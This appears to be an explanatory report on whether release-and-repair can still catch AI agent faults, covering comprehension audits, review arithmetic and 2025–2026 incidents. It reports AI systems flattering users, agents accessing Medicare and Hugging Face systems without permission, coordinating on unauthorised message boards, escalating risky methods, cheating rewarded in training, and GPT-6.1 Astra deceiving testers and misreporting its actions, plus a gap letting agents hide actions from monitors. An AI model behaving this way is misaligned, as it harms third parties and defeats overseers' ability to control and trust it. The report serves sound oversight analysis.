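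Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people responsible for the work instead of the work itself. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work and ask its contributors to explain it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors can use AI to find and display the work but not to answer questions. The auditors judge what the contributors understood when they approved the work, not what they learned afterwards.

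The auditors expect the team to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process behind it, and to know the results well. They don't expect anyone to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field knows. At least one contributor must be able to answer questions on each important point. A failure stops the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap, and a unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything.

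One audit can cover hundreds of pull requests or agent runs, so a company needs far fewer audits than it would need sampled outputs. If a quarter of its projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but they are poor at finding an isolated one unless auditors have signs of where to look. Audits may also change behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to a machine.

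Most of the cost of an audit is the auditors, who need specialist knowledge, access to the code and time to learn how the company works. If fewer engineers can still read code closely, the company will also have fewer people who can do audits. A team can also understand its work thoroughly and still be wrong, as the physicists who believed in the aether were.

#### Dividing the hours

Suppose the company's engineers have 667 hours a month to review the agent's 10,000 outputs, enough to read 4,000 at ten minutes each. They could spend 167 hours reading 1,000 outputs chosen at random. If they found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 30 of the month's outputs were faulty, or fewer than about 60 if they miss half the faults in what they read. They could spend the other 500 hours on the changes that could do the most harm, such as those to payments, private data and the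 structure of the database. This would use their time much better than reading the first 4,000 outputs to arrive.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how closely, and to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review. They also advise keeping a record of the code that people no longer read, so that engineers know where to start looking when something breaks.

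## Deciding whether trial and error can still correct the system

Most software firms release a product, wait for complaints and fix what breaks. The company can treat its agent the same way as long as this cycle removes the faults that matter. Claim 4 is that the cycle stops correcting a system once its serious faults are no longer visible.

### Five conditions

Trial and error corrects a fault only if all of these hold:

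1. Somebody sees the failure and recognises it as one.
2. They see it before it does serious harm.
3. They can trace it to a cause.
4. They can undo it.
5. The repair removes the fault instead of hiding it.

An evaluator who accepts a wrong output doesn't know to fix it. A customer may notice the fault later, after it has had time to do damage. Suppose a faulty script corrupts 20 customer records a week. If an engineer notices after two weeks, there are 40 records to restore, and after a year there are 1,040. If the developer releases a new version of the agent every four weeks, 13 versions will have come out by the end of that year, and each may have written code that relies on the corrupted records.

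Poor visibility also makes causes harder to find. A crash usually shows which line of code failed, but a fault that appears only as customers leaving doesn't show where the problem is. If an update combined six changes, the company could test all 64 combinations of them, but this helps only if it can measure whether the fault is present. A company that missed the fault before release probably has no such measurement.

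Some failures can't be undone no matter how soon someone notices them, such as sending a private message to the wrong person. Others can be undone only for a while. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can reverse a bad database change if it notices the change within a week, but not if it notices after two months.

A repair can also hide the fault. Suppose the agent produces 100 faulty outputs a month, and customers recognise and report 25 of them. A repair that prevents 80% of all the faults leaves 20, of which customers report 5. A repair that prevents 80% of the faults customers recognise and none of the others also cuts reports to 5, but it leaves 80 faulty outputs. Since complaints fall equally in both cases, the company has to judge a repair by a check that wasn't used to make it, such as the long review.

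### Flattery that users noticed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users and experts soon complained that the updated model flattered people and agreed with almost anything, including delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic model update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good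 results and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on those same ratings. A model that had learned to please people who press thumbs-up would do well on both the reward and the test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI was less sure of the cause, but suspected that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had combined to cause the problem.

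Trial and error worked here because the failure was obvious to the people it affected and OpenAI still had the old model. However, OpenAI couldn't take back bad advice that people had already followed. Going back to the earlier GPT-4o removed the excess sycophancy, but that doesn't show that the earlier version had none. Sharma and colleagues had measured milder sycophancy in five assistants in 2023.

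### Agents that left their tests

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff there read the email the next day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from emails tabled in the Australian parliament.

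OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the incident and another 29 to tell the agency, which learned of it 84 days after it happened. The agent had retrieved non-public statistics and internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. But the delay had nothing to do with how harmless the data was, so the agency would probably have learned just as late about a worse loss.

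In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team at the company had noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

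An outage on 4 July led OpenAI's security team to rebuild the affected service, and the rebuild incidentally wiped the message board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had set up another board. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found they had already been revoked.

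People at OpenAI had therefore seen parts of the problem well before it caused harm. But the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they repaired a broken service and left the agents' behaviour unchanged. Trial and error works only if the person who sees a failure recognises its importance and can stop the system.

OpenAI later identified several causes. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods instead. This fits the earlier argument that missed failures grow most on tasks the agent can't do. OpenAI also found that one of the model's training runs had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, which may have made such behaviour more likely.

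The model also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In a later evaluation based on the same test, using ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could cut the rate at which the model compromised systems by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but it also means that the safeguards were suppressing the model's tendency to compromise systems, and anyone who judged the model only with safeguards on would have underestimated that tendency.

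### Faster alarms

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs, but not during these tests. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

In a later incident, a monitor caught a problem as it happened, but stopping it took much longer. On 20 September, a research model in training got limited access to the internet. A monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. It isn't clear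 whether this alert counted as severe.

Live monitoring seems to have shortened another delay. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the monitoring had allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours.

### A release that testers stopped

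Testers caught failures in GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, which OpenAI had planned for October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also continued with tasks without asking for permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. OpenAI shelved the release in September.

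After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when other results looked good. This time such concerns did block a release, so the company appears to have learned from its earlier mistake.

The repair may be harder. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The persistence that helps an agent get past ordinary obstacles is dangerous when the obstacle is a limit on what it may do. OpenAI still had to find the root cause. It planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and reward the right behaviour through further reinforcement learning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

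That training could make the model more honest, or only teach it to avoid the false reports that testers recognise. Scores on the tests that exposed the problem would improve either way. OpenAI would need to test the repaired model on situations that its trainers hadn't used, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks.

### What the record leaves out

| Episode | When it happened | When somebody saw it | Who saw it | What they did |
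|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users | Released 24–25 April 2025 | Doubts before release, clear by 27 April | A few testers, then users and OpenAI staff | OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April |
| Agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review of old records | Told the agency on 10 September |
| Agents enter Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | Warning signs from late May, public on 16 July | Some OpenAI staff, then Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, quarantined the model and delayed training |
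| Research model reaches the internet | 20 September 2026 | 15 minutes later | An automatic monitor | OpenAI stopped the run, then paused work with its most capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its permissions | In tests before release | By September 2026 | OpenAI's testers | Shelved the October release |

Supporters of trial and error can point out that somebody eventually saw every failure in the table and that OpenAI changed its practices afterwards. The delay before OpenAI knew also fell, from weeks in the Medicare case to minutes in September. Critics can reply that users or a victim raised the alarm in two of the five cases, and that in both, staff had already noticed warning signs but had not stopped the system.

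The table can't settle the argument because it includes only failures that somebody saw. The 15-minute delay in September is for a failure that the monitor caught, and a failure it missed would not appear in the table. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only when it searched its old records. That search and others since July have led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

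Outside reviewers have seen only parts of the record. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a separate pilot review, the two groups found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this when they published their findings in October.

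The company can estimate how many failures its own record leaves out if two separate searches cover the same outputs. Ecologists use this method to count animals. If the first search finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m faults turn up in both, then

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the long review finds 40 faults, customers report 20, and 10 faults are on both lists. The review found half of the faults customers reported, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 80. The two searches found 50 between them, so about 30 remain. But both searches are likely to find the most obvious faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither customers nor reviewers could recognise.

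### Whether bad work gives itself away

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's term for releasing systems gradually and learning from their use. The argument for it is that people should encounter a system's faults while the harm is still small, because tests can't anticipate everything users will do. OpenAI drew this lesson from a GPT-4o update that flattered users, writing that real use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. More of the same tests wouldn't have exposed the flattery, since the update had already passed them.

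A broader argument is that bad work usually has effects people can notice. Code that passes a test by cheating often doesn't do its job, so its users notice. A bad head of marketing loses customers, which the owner can see without understanding the marketing plan. An owner could also wait a year after an agent had made a profit before rewarding it, while accountants and lawyers looked for wrongdoing. People could supervise much commercial work this way without getting better at judging the work itself.

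Trial and error works best when the person harmed is also the customer. ChatGPT's users saw the flattery, but Services Australia didn't know it had anything to complain about. Waiting a year also assumes that the harm isn't urgent, and that the agent can't interfere with the accounts or the people who check them. Bridge design is an exception, because a fault may appear years later and kill people. Critics of trial and error argue that making very capable AI systems safe is another exception.

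In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), a LessWrong post, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if trial and error can solve alignment, people will probably solve it in the ordinary course of engineering, so researchers should concentrate on situations where trial and error fails. In one, a system's abilities grow too fast for anyone to correct it. In another, the system behaves well only until it no longer has to. Trial and error also fails when people don't notice the problem, and Wentworth worries that training on human approval makes problems harder to notice.

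The Hugging Face incident weakens the optimistic half of his argument. Staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the intrusion but didn't prevent it, so ordinary engineering doesn't always solve visible problems. Deciding who must act on an alert, for example, is useful even where trial and error could succeed.

Bowkis and colleagues note that repeated testing has often corrected bad judgement in science, though it works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. Alignment lacks a safe way to run the decisive test. If researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe, they may find out only after deploying it, when it could already have caused a catastrophe.

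One plan is for each generation of AI agents to help assess the next. If each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is about 60%. The real chance could be higher if researchers get better at assessment, or lower if a dangerous generation passes and then helps to assess its successor.

The 2026 incidents show that recovery from a model's misbehavior is sometimes possible. OpenAI quarantined the model that had driven the Hugging Face intrusion and continued working. But Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with much more capable systems, so the disagreement is about whether weaker systems will give warnings that still apply to stronger ones.

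*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, accepts that trial and error works for now, because people can still read a record of what a model did, recognise a problem and correct it. The author expects this to get harder as models do things too complex for people to follow and become better at hiding bad behaviour. Developers might then need a training method that works the first time, and they would have to test it in advance on models with deliberately planted faults. The essay also recommends studying what happens inside models, because a model that gets better at behaving well in tests may not get better at hiding what it is computing.

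The 2026 incidents fit the essay's description of the present. Once OpenAI's staff read the records, they could tell what the agents had done, and the agents had often written in their reasoning that they had doubts about permission. The failures went unnoticed because nobody was reading the right records, or because the people who had read them didn't pass on what they knew. The incidents are strong evidence for the part of claim 4 that concerns reviewers' time. They provide little evidence about failures that reviewers couldn't recognise even after reading everything, since a record of known incidents could hardly contain many of those.

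### When to hold a release

The company doesn't need to settle that dispute before deciding about its own agent. Let p be the chance that a new version has a serious fault and q the chance that somebody notices the fault in time. Let r be the cost of a fault noticed in time and L the cost of one noticed too late. Then

$$\text{expected cost of releasing} = p\,[\,q\,r + (1-q)\,L\,]$$

Suppose p is 10%, an early catch costs $10,000, a late one costs $10 million, and delaying the release for a month to look for faults costs $50,000. If q is 99%, releasing now costs about $11,000 on average, so the company should release. If q is 90%, releasing now costs about $101,000, so the company should wait if the month would find most serious faults. The two choices cost the same when q is about 95%. A modest decline in engineers' ability to see failures can therefore reverse the decision, even if the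 agent is no more likely to fail.

Averages are a poor guide when a loss is permanent. With q at 99%, each release has a 0.1% chance of a serious fault that nobody notices in time, so the chance of at least one over 100 releases is about 10%. A company that can pay for the damage can treat it as a business expense. If the damage would end the company or harm people who can't be compensated, later successes don't make up for it.

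### Four responses and their costs

When a condition fails, an organisation can narrow what the system does, slow down, demand evidence of safety in advance, or go ahead and accept the risk openly. Developers and governments tried or proposed versions of all four in 2026.

**Narrowing the tasks** means limiting the system to work where people would see a failure and could reverse it. OpenAI did something similar when it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with internet access blocked. Under such limits, the company's engineers would have to do the excluded work themselves, and a model that trains without the internet may learn less about using it.

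**Slowing or holding** gives developers time to find out what is wrong. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It reported that this took substantial engineering effort, came at significant cost and delayed its research. It paused again after the September incident, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a model that did complex tasks better.

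A pause is worthwhile only if people use it to look for faults. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Harder routes may still exist, and agents may miss the same weaknesses as the people and models that built the defences.

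A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If one is required, a developer can't release a system just because nobody has seen a serious failure. The developer has to show why such a failure would be unlikely, or why someone would see it in time.

Governments have moved in this direction, though their plans don't amount to a full safety case. An Australian parliamentary inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In November the Australian government said it would create a regulator to evaluate models independently and fine companies, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It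 plans to introduce the law in 2027. In the United States, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

A safety case takes months of expert work, and the experts have to be able to judge it. If its evidence rests on shared assumptions, a long safety case can create more confidence than it deserves. Safety cases are therefore least reliable for the most advanced systems, where trial and error is also least safe.

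**Accepting the risk openly** means writing down which condition fails, why the organisation is going ahead and what would make it stop, and telling the people who could be harmed. OpenAI did part of this when it published the UK AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, sometimes attacked outside software projects in simulated tests. According to Mint, the institute found Astra more likely to do this than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

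Publishing a risk doesn't mean that the people exposed to it have agreed. Services Australia hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's research, and nobody had warned it. Australian law at the time let OpenAI and Anthropic choose whether to report such incidents. Both companies acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a law that required reporting. Reporting an incident afterwards helps the victim limit the damage, but it doesn't give them a say in whether to run the risk.

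### The company's decision

The company can choose a different response for each kind of work the agent does, depending on which condition is weakest there.

| Work | Weakest condition | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts that convert files | None, since a fault shows on first use | Release and repair | An occasional broken file |
| Changes to the payment system | Harm may come before anyone notices | Release to a few customers first, and wait longer than such faults usually take to show | Slower updates |
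| Redesign of the database | Faults may show after a year, when reversal is difficult | Keep the old database running alongside the new one, and make the change in stages | Paying for two systems |
| Conclusions about what research implies | Nobody may ever see the error | Let the agent gather evidence, and have people draw the conclusion | Experts' time, and their own mistakes |

Waiting works for payments only if the company knows how long faults usually take to appear. Its records include only faults that have already appeared, so it should wait longer than they suggest and search for faults in the meantime. For the database, it should regularly compare the two systems' answers, because keeping an unused backup doesn't reveal errors.

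Before anything goes wrong, the company should also decide who can stop the agent. That person needs to see alerts from every team and should be able to stop the agent without first proving that it is at fault.
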